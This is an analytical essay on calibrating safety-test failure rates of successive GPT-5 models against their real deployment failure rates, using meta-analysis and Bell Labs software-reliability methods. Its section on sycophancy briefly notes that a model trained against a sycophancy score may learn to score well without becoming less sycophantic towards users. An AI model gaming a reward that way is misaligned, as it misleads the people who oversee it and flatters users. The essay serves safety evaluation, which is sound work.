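Statisticians face the same problem in meta-analysis, where they pool several studies of one question and want to know whether the studies disagree by more than chance. In this setting each release takes the place of a study. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, reviewed 16 ways to estimate the real variance. One of the simplest, the Hedges–Olkin estimator, subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance:

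real variance = observed variance of log k − average of SE(log k)²

If the result is negative, the estimate is zero.

Suppose that every release had 400 test items per category and 500,000 deployment turns. For violence, the observed variance is 0.048 and the average sampling variance would be 0.038. Subtracting gives a real variance of 0.010, or a spread of 0.10, so chance would account for about four-fifths of the observed variance. With 140 test items per category, the sampling variance would be 0.074, which exceeds the observed variance, so the estimated real variance would be zero. The violence data are therefore compatible with a factor that never changed.

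For hate, the observed variance is 1.00 and the sampling variance under the same assumptions would be 0.06, which leaves a real spread (standard deviation) of 0.97. The conclusion that most of the variance is real hardly depends on the invented counts. A test needs at least 47 items to produce GPT-5.2's failure rate of 2.1%, because one failure in 46 already rounds to 2.2%. Even with 47 items and only 200,000 turns per release, sampling would explain less than half of the variance. The rest is real in that larger samples would not remove it, but it may come from a change of grader as easily as from a change in the models.

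The subtraction can remove too much. All the releases answer the same prompts, so if the test happens to contain unusually hard ones, every model's test failure rate rises. This shared error shifts every log k by a similar amount and adds little to the variation between releases, but the sampling formula includes all of it. Subtracting the full amount therefore makes the factor look more consistent across releases than it is.

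Four releases are also very few. Veroniki and colleagues report that in simulations these variance estimates were particularly inaccurate when a meta-analysis had few studies, and warn against relying on the point estimate alone. An estimate of zero for violence is therefore weak evidence that the factor will hold. They also note that rare events bias the standard calculation, and mention that one remedy is to model the exact distribution of the counts instead of treating each log rate as a measurement with normally distributed error. A developer with the raw counts could do this and keep releases with no failures in the analysis without any adjustment.

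### No failures on the test

To avoid dividing by zero when a model fails no test items, a developer can use Jeffreys smoothing, as Williams and colleagues do for zero counts. It replaces the raw rate K/N with

(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

This is equivalent to adding one imaginary item that the model half fails and half passes. In Bayesian terms, the formula gives the posterior mean of the rate under a standard prior that does not strongly favour any result.

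Smoothing barely changes the rate when there are many failures. For example, 40 out of 400 becomes 10.1% instead of 10%. With no failures, the added half determines the result, so 0 out of 400 becomes 0.125%. Laplace smoothing, a common alternative that adds one failure and one pass, gives 0.249%. Switching from the first method to the second halves k, even though the model and its users are the same.

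For extremism, no model had any test failures, and deployment rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns. Jeffreys smoothing on a 400-item test would give every model a test rate of 0.125%, and factors of 0.0008, 0.0160, 0.0064 and 0.0369. Because the test rate is the same for every model, these factors are only the deployment rates on another scale. With a 1,000-item test, all four would be 2.5 times as high.

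Such a factor can make the forecast much too high when a later model does fail the test. GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the extremism items in OpenAI's April 2026 results. Multiplying this by GPT-5.4's factor of 0.0369 gives a forecast of 277 extremist replies per 100,000 turns, 60 times GPT-5.4's actual rate. Laplace smoothing would give 139, and Jeffreys smoothing with 1,000 test items would give about 690. When the new model has no test failures, the forecast is too low. Williams and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4's zero for non-violent wrongdoing, but the actual rate was 11.4. It is better to leave the factor blank and forecast these categories from past deployment rates.

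The effect of smoothing gives a lower bound on N, the number of turns in GPT-5.2's deployment sample. Williams and colleagues report GPT-5.2's deployment rates both as raw frequencies and as a baseline, which they define with Jeffreys smoothing. For rare failures, smoothing raises a rate by about 0.5/N. The baseline is 0.1 per 100,000 higher than the raw rate in five of the nine categories and identical to one decimal place in the other four. The increase must therefore be below 0.1 per 100,000, so N is above 500,000. If both sets of figures come from the same data, GPT-5.2's rates are based on far more turns than the 200,000 conversations listed for it would suggest, and its rate of 17.8 per 100,000 for hate represents at least 89 failures. The small test counts are then the more likely source of noise in its factor.

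### No failures in deployment

Some failures appear on the test but never in the deployment sample. Dividing the deployment rate of zero by the test rate gives a factor k of zero, which would forecast no failures for every later model, however badly it did on the test. The release also can't be included in an average of log k, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Smoothing would again only replace the zero with an arbitrary number.

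A sample with no failures still gives an upper limit on the deployment rate. If the true rate is d, the chance of no failures in N independent turns is (1 − d)^N, or about e^(−dN). This is 5% when dN is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on d is about 3/N. The limit is 0.43 per 100,000 turns for a sample of 700,000 turns, and 1.5 per 100,000 for a sample of 200,000.

Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups such as one age group. A developer could apply it to conversations in one language, with N as the number of turns in that language. When a study found no events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For a language model,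 thoroughness mostly means the grader's detection rate. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × N).

A model can have no failures in a sample and still have a failure rate above zero. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI scored GPT-5.2 as 100.0000% safe for extremism on a sample of real traffic. Williams and colleagues later measured 0.8 failures per 100,000 turns for the same model. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 turns would contain no failures about one time in five.

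The limit is higher for failures that nobody has defined yet. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.4's conversations for new kinds of misalignment. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, with about 700,000 sampled items, they could rule out only new kinds with a rate above 2.86 per 100,000, nearly seven times the limit for a failure with its own grader.

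If a release had no failures in N deployment turns, dividing 3/N by its test failure rate gives an upper limit on k. A model that failed 5% of the test and none of 700,000 turns has a k below about 0.00009, treating the test rate as exact. Every value between zero and that limit fits the data, so the limit can be used to forecast a new model's maximum failure rate, provided the same k applies to it, but not to make a best estimate.

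The rule also applies to test results, where it gives a lower bound on k. If GPT-5.4 had no failures for non-violent wrongdoing in 400 test items, its true test rate was probably below 0.75% and its factor above 0.015. This bound is almost nine times GPT-5.2's factor in the table. But it is compatible with the factors of 0.024 and 0.019 that OpenAI's April scores imply for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which supports the suspicion that the March scores mixed two grading methods. When neither the test nor the deployment sample contains a failure, the data put no limit on k, because either true rate could be arbitrarily small.

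## Forecasting a new model's deployment rate

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it had three earlier models in the series to learn from. Their calibration factors differed by at most 1.6x for violence, but by almost 9x for hate. A developer in this position has to decide how to combine differing factors and how much to adjust the forecast based on the new test result.

### The three formulas

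The simplest approach is to average the past factors and treat the result as a constant. The right average is the geometric mean:

k_mean = (k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ)^(1/n)

d_new = k_mean × e_new

The geometric mean averages the factors on a logarithmic scale, so one very high factor raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. For hate, the ordinary average of the three factors is 0.0039 and the geometric mean is 0.0027. The geometric mean also gives the same forecast whether the developer divides deployment rates by test rates or test rates by deployment rates. With ordinary averages, the two choices would give forecasts for hate that differ by a factor of two.

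For violence, the geometric mean is 0.00094. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the violence test, so the forecast is 0.00094 × 0.169, or about 15.9 failures per 100,000 turns. The formula assumes that the factor varies from release to release around a fixed value with no trend, and that the deployment rate is proportional to the test rate.

A fitted line relaxes the assumption of proportionality:

log d = α log e + β

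Williams and colleagues used this formula to forecast GPT-5.4's deployment rates from its Challenging Prompts results. They fitted a separate line for each category by least squares, with one point for each of the three earlier models. The slope α measures how strongly the predicted deployment rate depends on the test rate. If α is 0.5, a test rate four times as high predicts a deployment rate only twice as high. If α is 1, the forecast is the test rate multiplied by a constant. If α is 0, the forecast is the geometric mean of the past deployment rates, whatever the test result.

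Drift gives us good reason to expect a slope below 1. In the earlier invented example, where half of the failures came from ordinary prompts, the test rate halved while the deployment rate fell by only a quarter, which corresponds to an α of about 0.4. The line can capture this, but it has two unknowns in each category, and OpenAI had only three points from which to estimate them.

The third formula, familiar from the single-predecessor case, carries over the relative change and ignores all the older releases:

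d_new = d_prev × (e_new / e_prev)

The formula has a practical advantage: it uses test results only as a ratio, so it still works if the test reports an average severity score instead of a failure rate. People apply it informally when they read in a system card that a failure became half as common on the test and conclude that users will see it half as often. This informal use matters because OpenAI says it uses Challenging Prompts for its system cards and launch decisions.

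### The Bell Labs factor

The Bell Labs engineers who first calibrated software tests in this way had a more elaborate model to work with, because software contains individual faults that testers find and remove. A software reliability growth model describes how failures become rarer as this goes on. Asthana, Bauer and Zhang (2007), in *Method for determining field software reliability metrics*, a patent application from Bell Labs' parent company Lucent, give one version. After t hours of testing, the expected number of faults found is

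M(t) = a × (1 − exp(−b × t))

where a is the number of faults at the start and b is the per-fault failure rate, meaning how often one remaining fault causes a failure. After T hours, a × exp(−b × T) faults remain. Multiplying that number by b gives the program's failure rate at the end of testing.

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults and b is 0.01 per hour. After 230 hours of testing, about 10 faults remain, and together they cause a failure every 10 hours. Customers will see failures far less often. Zhang, Jeske and Pham (2002) used the calibration factor described earlier, here written K, to convert the testers' failure rate into the customers' (*Calibrating software reliability models when the test environment does not match the user environment*).

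K runs in the opposite direction to the calibration factor k used for language models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2006), in *Software reliability growth model with change-point and environmental function*, restate its definition:

K = b_test / b_field

Here b_test and b_field are the average per-fault failure rates during system test and in the field. A K of 50 means that a fault causes failures 50 times as often under test as in customers' hands, so the forecaster divides by K:

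field failure rate = (b_test / K) × remaining faults

In the example, one failure every 10 hours under test becomes one every 500 hours in deployment. Multiplying by K instead of dividing would give a forecast of five failures an hour, 2,500 times the correct rate.

For a new product with no earlier releases, *Accounting for realities when estimating the field failure rate of software* recommends borrowing the conversion factor from related projects that have both test and field data. A developer releasing its first model of a new type would have to do something similar, but would have less reason to trust the borrowed factor.

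Jeske, Zhang and Pham (2005), in *Adjusting software failure rates that are estimated from test data*, extended the method in two ways. First, they rescaled the number of remaining faults as well as the rate at which each one causes failures. This makes sense if, for example, customers never use some of the features that testers exercise, because faults in those features will never affect them. Second, they derived likelihood ratio tests to check, from earlier releases, whether the test and field environments differ significantly. These tests compare the fit of a model in which test and field share the same parameters with the fit of one in which the parameters can differ. If the second model fits hardly any better, calibration may be unnecessary. They applied both extensions to two telecommunications case studies. According to Bell Labs' abstract for the paper, test data alone usually give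 a pessimistic estimate of the field failure rate, as a hard test set does for a language model.

Calibration appealed to engineers partly because it let them use reliability growth models without first rebuilding their tests to match customers' behaviour. *Some Successful Approaches to Software Reliability Modeling in Industry* (2005), which describes work on Lucent projects, criticises the "widespread use of ad-hoc test environments", for which growth models were not designed.

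The Lucent patent application describes K as consistent across the releases of a product, or even across a product family, but Zhao and colleagues argued that it should vary with time. They took failure records from two older software projects, split each record at the week when the testing changed, and compared how quickly testers found faults before and after. The ratio between the two rates fell roughly exponentially over the following weeks. Their data compare two phases of testing, so they are only indirect evidence about test and field, but they show that a change in testing methods can shift such a ratio considerably within one project.

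The growth model has no obvious equivalent for language models. Nobody can list a language model's faults and cross them off as engineers fix them, and a round of training may change thousands of responses at once. But the idea of learning the mismatch from earlier releases still applies.

### Forecasting GPT-5.4 from its predecessors

The published data are enough to try all three formulas on GPT-5.4. The table covers the seven categories in which every model had at least one test failure. The fitted-line forecasts come from Williams and colleagues, who corrected an error in their original calculation after seeing the outcomes. The other forecasts follow from the published rates. All figures are failures per 100,000 assistant turns.

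| Category | Observed | No change | Constant factor | Fitted line | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 56.0 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 48.3 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 53.9 | 152.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.4 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 21.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 23.7 | 34.4 |
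| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Typical error | | 1.45x | 1.67x | 1.55x | 1.66x |

The typical error is the geometric mean of the seven multiplicative errors. By this measure, all three formulas did worse than assuming no change. A developer using any of them would usually have been within a factor of two, but none was accurate enough to justify the extra work of collecting test results.

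The no-change forecast did best overall because it was rarely far off, with an error below 1.6x in five of the seven categories, although it was not the closest of the four forecasts in any category. The constant-factor and relative-change forecasts were excellent in some categories and poor in others. Both did worst on self-harm, where the test failure rate fell much further than the deployment rate.

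Relative change also performs poorly on the earlier releases. Its typical error is 1.95x when forecasting GPT-5.1 from GPT-5 over eight categories, compared with 1.84x for assuming no change. When forecasting GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.1, its error is 2.22x, compared with 1.40x for no change. Averaging the factors of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 lowers the GPT-5.2 error only slightly, to 1.99x.

One reason is that the test rates, unlike the deployment rates, tended to move together across categories. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the test rate rose in all eight categories that had any failures, but the deployment rate rose in only four. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the test rate fell in all eight, while the deployment rate rose in three. The test may have been measuring something general that matters less in everyday use, such as how readily a model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong.

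Williams and colleagues found that Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in deployment rate in 16 of 27 cases across the three transitions, and in 7 of the 13 cases where that rate changed by 1.5x or more. These counts are slightly harsh because they treat extremism, where the test rate was always zero, as three misses. Without extremism, the test was right in 16 of 24 cases, and in 7 of the 10 large changes. That is better than a coin toss, but too unreliable to support a forecast that changes in full proportion to the test rate.

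The ranking of the formulas is also sensitive to individual categories and test scores. Without sexual content, the fitted line and the no-change forecast tie at about 1.5x. The relative-change forecast for hate, one of the best in the table, used a test failure rate of 2.1% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI revised to 7.3% in April. With the revised rate, the same formula would have forecast a fall to 13.9 per 100,000 instead of a rise to 48.3, and missed the observed 39.0 by 2.8x. Seven categories from one release are too few to establish which formula is best, but they show that the test-based forecasts had no clear advantage over simply forecasting no change.

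### How the fitted line failed

The line's largest error among the seven categories is for hate, but its error for sexual content is nearly as large and more instructive. These were the three points available:

| Model | Test failure rate | Deployment failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |

Among the three earlier models, deployment failures were highest for the model with the best test score and lowest for the one with the worst. Least squares therefore gives a slope of about −0.96, which implies that doubling the test failure rate would roughly halve the failures users see. GPT-5.4 had a higher test failure rate than any of its predecessors, 6.7%, so the line gave it the lowest forecast, 53.9. Its actual deployment rate was 110.2, the highest of the four models.

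The usual checks on a regression would not have caught this. The line explains about 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the deployment rate, but with three points and two unknowns, a fit that close can easily occur by chance. If test and deployment rates were unrelated, the three models would still fall in reversed order one time in six. Chance alone would therefore be expected to produce one or two such reversals among eight categories, and there are two. The other is violent wrongdoing, with a slope of about −0.6. The line distorted that forecast less because GPT-5.4's test rate happened to be close to the middle of the earlier range.

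A forecaster could reject a negative slope because worse behaviour on a test is unlikely to cause better behaviour in use. Replacing both negative slopes with zero would have reduced the error for sexual content from 2.0x to 1.6x. The typical error across the seven categories would have fallen only from 1.55x to 1.52x, because the forecast for violent wrongdoing would have become slightly worse.

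The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was wrong for a different reason. The slope was plausible, at about 0.8, but the earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of the test, and GPT-5.4 failed none of it. Even after smoothing, its test failure rate was far below the range used to fit the line. The forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 11.4.

How far the line had to extrapolate depended on the size of the test. Judging by the forecast, OpenAI's test set for this category probably had around 300 prompts, which would make zero failures count as a rate of about 0.17%. The same perfect score would have produced a forecast of about 1.5 on 100 prompts and about 0.3 on 1,000. The other two formulas, which both assume full proportionality, would have done even worse than the line, each forecasting about 0.3.

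Some of this error probably comes from the March scores, which seem to have mixed two grading methods. If we use OpenAI's revised rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, keep the same smoothing, and average the two models' factors, the forecast is about 3 per 100,000. That is still too low by nearly a factor of four, but much closer than 0.3.

None of the three earlier models failed a single extremism item. If all three had answered the same number of prompts, their smoothed test rates would have been identical, and no slope could have been fitted. The only sensible forecast would then have been the geometric mean of the earlier deployment rates, about 0.5 per 100,000. OpenAI's line gave 0.1. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI scored the models on slightly different numbers of prompts, which made the smoothed rates differ a little, and then fitted the line to those differences as if they reflected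 differences in behaviour. The observed rate was 4.6 per 100,000. The no-change forecast was also off by more than 5x.

Leaving these two categories out of the main comparison makes the test-based methods look better than they are. With all nine categories included, the line's typical error rises to about 3x and the no-change forecast's rises to about 1.6x.

### Trusting the test only in part

The no-change forecast ignores the new test result completely, and the relative-change forecast follows it all the way. In six of the seven categories in the main comparison, GPT-5.4's deployment rate moved in the same direction as its test rate, and in five of those six it moved less far in proportion. This suggests a forecast somewhere in between:

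d_new = d_prev × (e_new / e_prev)^α

With α at 0 this is the no-change forecast, and with α at 1 it is the relative-change forecast.

Bell Labs had a version of this idea before it had the calibration factor. *Estimating the failure rate of evolving software systems* (2000) combines the previous release's field record with a description of how the new release differs to form a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to plausible failure rates. Load tests on the new release then update this distribution. According to the paper, load tests alone are suspect because engineers base them on informed guesses about how customers will use the product, so the method uses the field record to keep the estimate realistic.

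A simple form of the same reasoning takes a weighted average of the two forecasts on the logarithmic scale. Let V_prev be the variance of the no-change forecast's errors and V_test the variance of the test-based forecast's errors, both in logarithms. If the errors are independent, the best weight for the test-based forecast is

w = V_prev / (V_prev + V_test)

When the test-based forecast is the relative-change forecast, the weight w equals α. If the test-based forecast's errors are typically twice as large as those of the no-change forecast, their variance is four times as large, and w is 0.2. The formula is only a guide, because both forecasts start from the same measured deployment rate and so their errors are not fully independent.

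Past releases can also provide a direct estimate of the exponent. Three points are too few to estimate a slope for one category, but eight categories with three points each provide 24. Using only GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a fit with one shared slope and a separate level for each category gives an α of about 0.23. At that value, doubling the test failure rate goes with a deployment rate about 17% higher. Two categories, sexual content involving minors and hate, largely determine the estimate because their test rates changed the most. Noise in the test scores also pushes the slope towards zero, which is acceptable for forecasting because the new model's score will be just as noisy.

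The formula does well on GPT-5.4. It forecasts 57.3 for harassment (63.4 observed), 22.4 for hate (39.0), 100.3 for sexual content (110.2), 9.8 for sexual content involving minors (12.3), 13.1 for violence (13.7), 26.8 for violent wrongdoing (15.9) and 3.7 for self-harm (3.7). Its typical error is 1.25x, compared with 1.45x for a forecast of no change, and it is closer in every category except violent wrongdoing. The formula also reduces the error when the test rate is zero. For non-violent wrongdoing, it forecasts about 5.5 failures per 100,000, which is too low by 2.1x, while the fitted line was too low by 16x.

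This result is somewhat suspect because, although the slope comes only from earlier models, the formula was chosen after seeing how the others failed on GPT-5.4. Repeating the exercise one release earlier, with a slope fitted to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 alone, gives a slope of about 0.49. The resulting forecasts for GPT-5.2 have a typical error of 1.45x, slightly worse than the 1.40x from assuming no change. One clear win and one narrow loss are limited evidence for the partial adjustment, but it did far better than full proportionality both times. A developer with data like OpenAI's would therefore have little reason to use an exponent of 1.

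### Sycophancy in GPT-5

The relative change on a test is sometimes close to the relative change in deployment. The clearest published case is the drop in sycophancy from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, described earlier with the A/B tests, which was 64% on the test and 69% to 75% in real traffic. OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists the two test scores correctly in its table but reverses them in the text, which would make the new model look nearly three times as sycophantic as the old one.

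The agreement is more impressive because OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models against sycophancy. It scored their responses to conversations representative of real traffic and used the score as a reward. A model trained this way may learn to score well without becoming much less sycophantic towards users. Sycophancy would then have fallen more on the test than in real use, but it fell slightly more in real use.

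Several features of this case favoured the formula. The test messages resembled real traffic, although OpenAI chose ones that could draw out a bad response. Challenging Prompts, by comparison, consists of conversations in which a model had already misbehaved. OpenAI was also trying to change the behaviour everywhere, so ordinary conversations probably improved along with the difficult ones. It measured both models at the same time in an A/B test, whereas the deployment rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from different months.

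A partial adjustment using the exponent of 0.23 estimated from Challenging Prompts would have given a forecast fall in sycophancy of only 21%. The forecast rate would have been about 2.6 times too high for free users and 3.2 times too high for paying users. Matching the observed falls would have required exponents of 1.1 and 1.4, respectively. A developer therefore has to estimate the exponent, like the calibration factor, separately for each kind of test.

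## Error bounds when only a few releases are known

A forecast of 15 failures per 100,000 turns is of limited use in a release decision if the true rate could just as well be 2 or 200. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the next release's value with a stated probability, here 95%. After three or four releases, this interval is usually very wide, mainly because so few releases are not enough to estimate well how much the calibration factor normally varies.

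### The interval for the next factor

Take the natural logarithm of each of the n past factors, and call their mean m and their standard deviation s. The next log k will differ from m for two reasons. The new release has its own deviation from the long-run average, with variance σ², and m is itself only an estimate of that average, with variance σ²/n. The two add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). The developer doesn't know σ and has to use s in its place, so the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in s. The interval is

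m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Adding log e_new to this interval gives an interval of the same width for the log of the deployment rate. To get the bounds on the ordinary scale, the developer multiplies and divides the constant-factor forecast by exp(t × s × √(1 + 1/n)). Since s comes from measured factors, it already includes the sampling error of a typical release, but a new model with far fewer test failures than its predecessors needs a wider interval.

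For GPT-5.4, n is 3 and t is 4.30. The table applies the formula to the published rates of the three earlier models. The spread is s, and the last three columns are in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Spread | Width either way | Forecast | 95% range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.41 | 7.8x | 44.3 | 5.7 to 346 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 1.09 | 220x | 15.4 | 0.07 to 3,400 | 39.0 |
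| Sexual content | 0.52 | 13x | 89.0 | 6.7 to 1,190 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.00 | 146x | 9.7 | 0.07 to 1,410 | 12.3 |
| Violence | 0.25 | 3.5x | 15.9 | 4.5 to 56 | 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.71 | 34x | 30.1 | 0.9 to 1,030 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 0.20 | 2.7x | 1.3 | 0.5 to 3.4 | 3.7 |

Six of the seven ranges contain the observed rate, but several are too wide to be useful. The range for hate runs from almost zero to one reply in 30.

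The miss is in self-harm, the category with the narrowest range. Its first three factors happened to lie close together, and GPT-5.4's was nearly three times their average. Three values often fall close together by chance. If log k is normally distributed, the spread of three releases is less than half the true spread 22% of the time. It is less than a quarter about 6% of the time, and the "95%" interval then has at most a 72% chance of containing the next factor. The 95% is an average over all possible samples, and coverage varies between them. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution for this reason, even where average coverage is about right.

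Medical statisticians met the same problem when they pooled clinical studies. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) argued that analysts were reporting the wrong range, because the usual confidence interval describes the average effect across studies, while a doctor or planner often needs the effect in the next setting. In their example, 14 studies compared how easily people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks. The 95% interval for the average difference ran from 0.19 to 0.53, clearly above zero, but the interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, which includes zero. With three releases of a language model, the interval for the next release's factor is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale as the interval for the average factor. A developer that reported the interval for the average instead would claim to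 know the factor for violence to within 1.9x, when the interval for the next release gives 3.5x.

Unlike the interval above, theirs predicts the true effect in a new study, with sampling error removed, and uses n − 2 degrees of freedom. Higgins and colleagues chose n − 2 as a compromise, because the analyst sees only noisy estimates of each study's effect and so knows less about the spread than n − 1 would imply. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this an ad hoc modification. Using n − 2 instead of n − 1 hardly matters with ten releases, but with three it raises t from 4.3 to 12.7. At a spread of 0.6 and with negligible sampling error, the range would grow from 20x to about 6,700x. For converting a measured test rate into a measured deployment rate, n − 1 is the better choice, because the developer is predicting another measured factor of the same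 kind as the ones it has.

Both versions assume that log k follows a normal distribution, and three points are too few to check this. Without the assumption, the range is much wider. Higgins and colleagues point out that Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees 95% coverage only at 4.47 standard deviations. Even if a developer knew the average and standard deviation of log k exactly, a standard deviation of 0.65 would give a range of 18x either way, compared with 3.6x under the normal distribution.

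### More releases

The next table shows how the 95% range shrinks as releases accumulate, if the spread stays at 0.6.

| Past releases | Width either way |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 11,000x |
| 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 8.5x |
| 5 | 6.2x |
| 6 | 5.3x |
| 10 | 4.2x |
| 20 | 3.6x |
| Unlimited | 3.2x |

More history cannot narrow the range below the value in the last row, which reflects real variation between releases. A developer that knew the spread was 0.6 and used three releases to estimate only the average would have a range of 3.9x. The increase from 3.9x to 20x comes from not knowing the spread.

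The fourth release therefore helps far more than the tenth. A long history also takes time to collect. OpenAI released the four models in the dataset over about seven months, and at that pace ten releases would take almost two years. By then, the oldest factors might deserve little weight.

Accepting less certainty narrows the range. With three releases and a spread of 0.6, an 80% interval extends a factor of 3.7 above and below the forecast. A developer concerned only about underestimates can also use a one-sided upper limit, which the actual rate has a 5% chance of exceeding. For violence, that limit is 2.3 times the forecast.

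### Borrowing from other categories

Using all the categories at once is a faster way to learn the spread. Their factors differ too much to share a single level, but may vary by similar amounts from one release to the next.

Averaging the variances of log k for the eight categories with usable factors gives 0.42, a pooled spread of 0.65. Each category contributes two degrees of freedom, for a total of 16, so t falls from 4.30 to 2.12 and every category's range extends a factor of 4.9 above and below its estimate. The range for hate narrows to 3.2 to 75 per 100,000, and the range for violence widens to 3.3 to 77. All seven observed rates in the first table fall inside the pooled ranges, including the rate for self-harm, whose range is now 0.3 to 6.1.

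Pooling assumes that violence and hate have the same true spread, although the measured spread for violence is less than a quarter of that for hate. With only three values per category, a difference this large can easily arise by chance; Bartlett's test for equal variances gives a p-value of about 0.33. Some of hate's spread may also come from the scoring. Replacing the March test rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the revised rates from OpenAI's April card reduces the range calculated for hate alone from 220x to 11x. This calculation mixes two sets of scores, since OpenAI published no revised rate for GPT-5, but it shows how much two test scores can change the apparent spread.

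Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves each category's variance towards the pooled value without making them equal:

adjusted variance = (f × pooled variance + 2 × own variance) / (f + 2)

Here f is the number of degrees of freedom given to the pooled value, and a larger f means more trust in that value. The developer then uses a t-distribution with f + 2 degrees of freedom. If f is 4, chosen only for illustration, the range is 4.7x for violence and 10x for hate. The range for hate is still wider than the range for violence, but far narrower than 220x.

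The eight categories come from the same three models, so they are not independent evidence. The factor rose in all eight between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the categories were independent, shared movements between releases as strong as those in the data would occur only about 3% of the time. A simple analysis of variance splits the pooled spread into a part that all categories share in a given release, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and a part specific to each category, with a standard deviation of 0.54. Accounting for the shared part reduces the degrees of freedom from 16 to roughly 10, which widens the range only slightly, from 4.9x wide to 5.3x wide.

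Shared shifts matter more when a developer reads several forecasts together. A new grader, a different test set or a general change in how the model handles long conversations could raise every factor at once. On these estimates, about one release in six would have a shared shift that raises all its factors by at least 1.4x. A developer that adds up its forecasts across categories therefore can't count on the errors cancelling. For the same reason, seven correct ranges for GPT-5.4 are much weaker evidence than seven independent successes would be.

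The same pooling gives a range for the no-change forecast. The same eight categories provide 16 changes in deployment rate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. If the average change is zero, these changes imply a range of 3.6x in either direction, narrower than the constant factor's 4.9x. The partial adjustment from the previous section, with its exponent of 0.23, has a slightly narrower range of about 3.2x, but this ignores the uncertainty in the exponent.

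These figures depend on which categories are pooled. Extremism has deployment rates but no usable factor, and Williams and colleagues report that its rate changed by 17.9x and then by 2.5x between the first three releases. Including it widens the no-change range to 6.8x, which would have covered the 5.6x jump in extremism with GPT-5.4 that the narrower range missed. Rare failures probably vary more, both in their true rates and through sampling noise, so a developer might pool them separately.

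### A hierarchical model and its prior

A hierarchical model does all of this in one calculation. For category c and release r, it assumes

measured log k = true log k + sampling error

true log k = level of category c + shift of release r + remainder

The level is the factor's usual value in that category. The shift is common to all categories in a release. The remainder has a separate spread in each category, and these spreads come from a common distribution. The model estimates that distribution together with the other unknowns. To forecast, the developer draws many possible values of the unknowns, adds a new shift and a new remainder each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

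The model assumes exchangeability. Higgins and colleagues explain that this means the true values may differ, but nobody can tell beforehand which will be larger. It doesn't require the releases to be random draws from a population, an assumption that would be hard to defend because companies design each model in response to the last. Exchangeability fails if the developer already has a reason to expect a higher factor, such as a steady upward trend or a new filter.

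The calculation also needs a prior distribution for the spread, which makes little difference with many releases but can dominate the result with three. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows this with data on coaching for a school aptitude test. A flat prior, which treats all spreads as equally plausible, gave sensible results for eight schools. When he kept only three schools, the flat prior left a long tail of spreads too large to be realistic. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off gently, removed much of the tail without distorting the plausible part. Gelman recommends such a prior when there are fewer than about five groups. The flat prior doesn't give a valid answer with fewer than three.

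The calibration factors show the same effect. The next table gives 95% ranges for GPT-5.4 under different priors, calculated separately for each category and ignoring sampling error. A half-normal prior is the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. With scale 1, it gives a spread above 2 about a 5% chance.

| Prior on the spread | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 190x | billions |
| None (the t formula above) | 3.5x | 220x |
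| Half-normal, scale 1 | 4.2x | 19x |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 2.8x | 7.6x |

The modest assumption that a spread above 2 is unlikely reduces the range for hate by more than a factor of ten. It also slightly widens the range for violence, because it allows that the three factors may have been close by luck. Halving the scale of the prior then cuts the range for hate by more than half, with no new data. A developer that publishes such a range should also publish the prior, and preferably the results under two or three alternative priors.

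Statisticians disagree somewhat about the best default prior for the spread. They used to choose an inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters because they thought it contained almost no information. Gelman found that this prior can strongly affect the result when the true spread may be close to zero, as it may be for violence. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for replacing it with the half-Cauchy. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found in simulations that half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, usually gave less biased estimates of the spread, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

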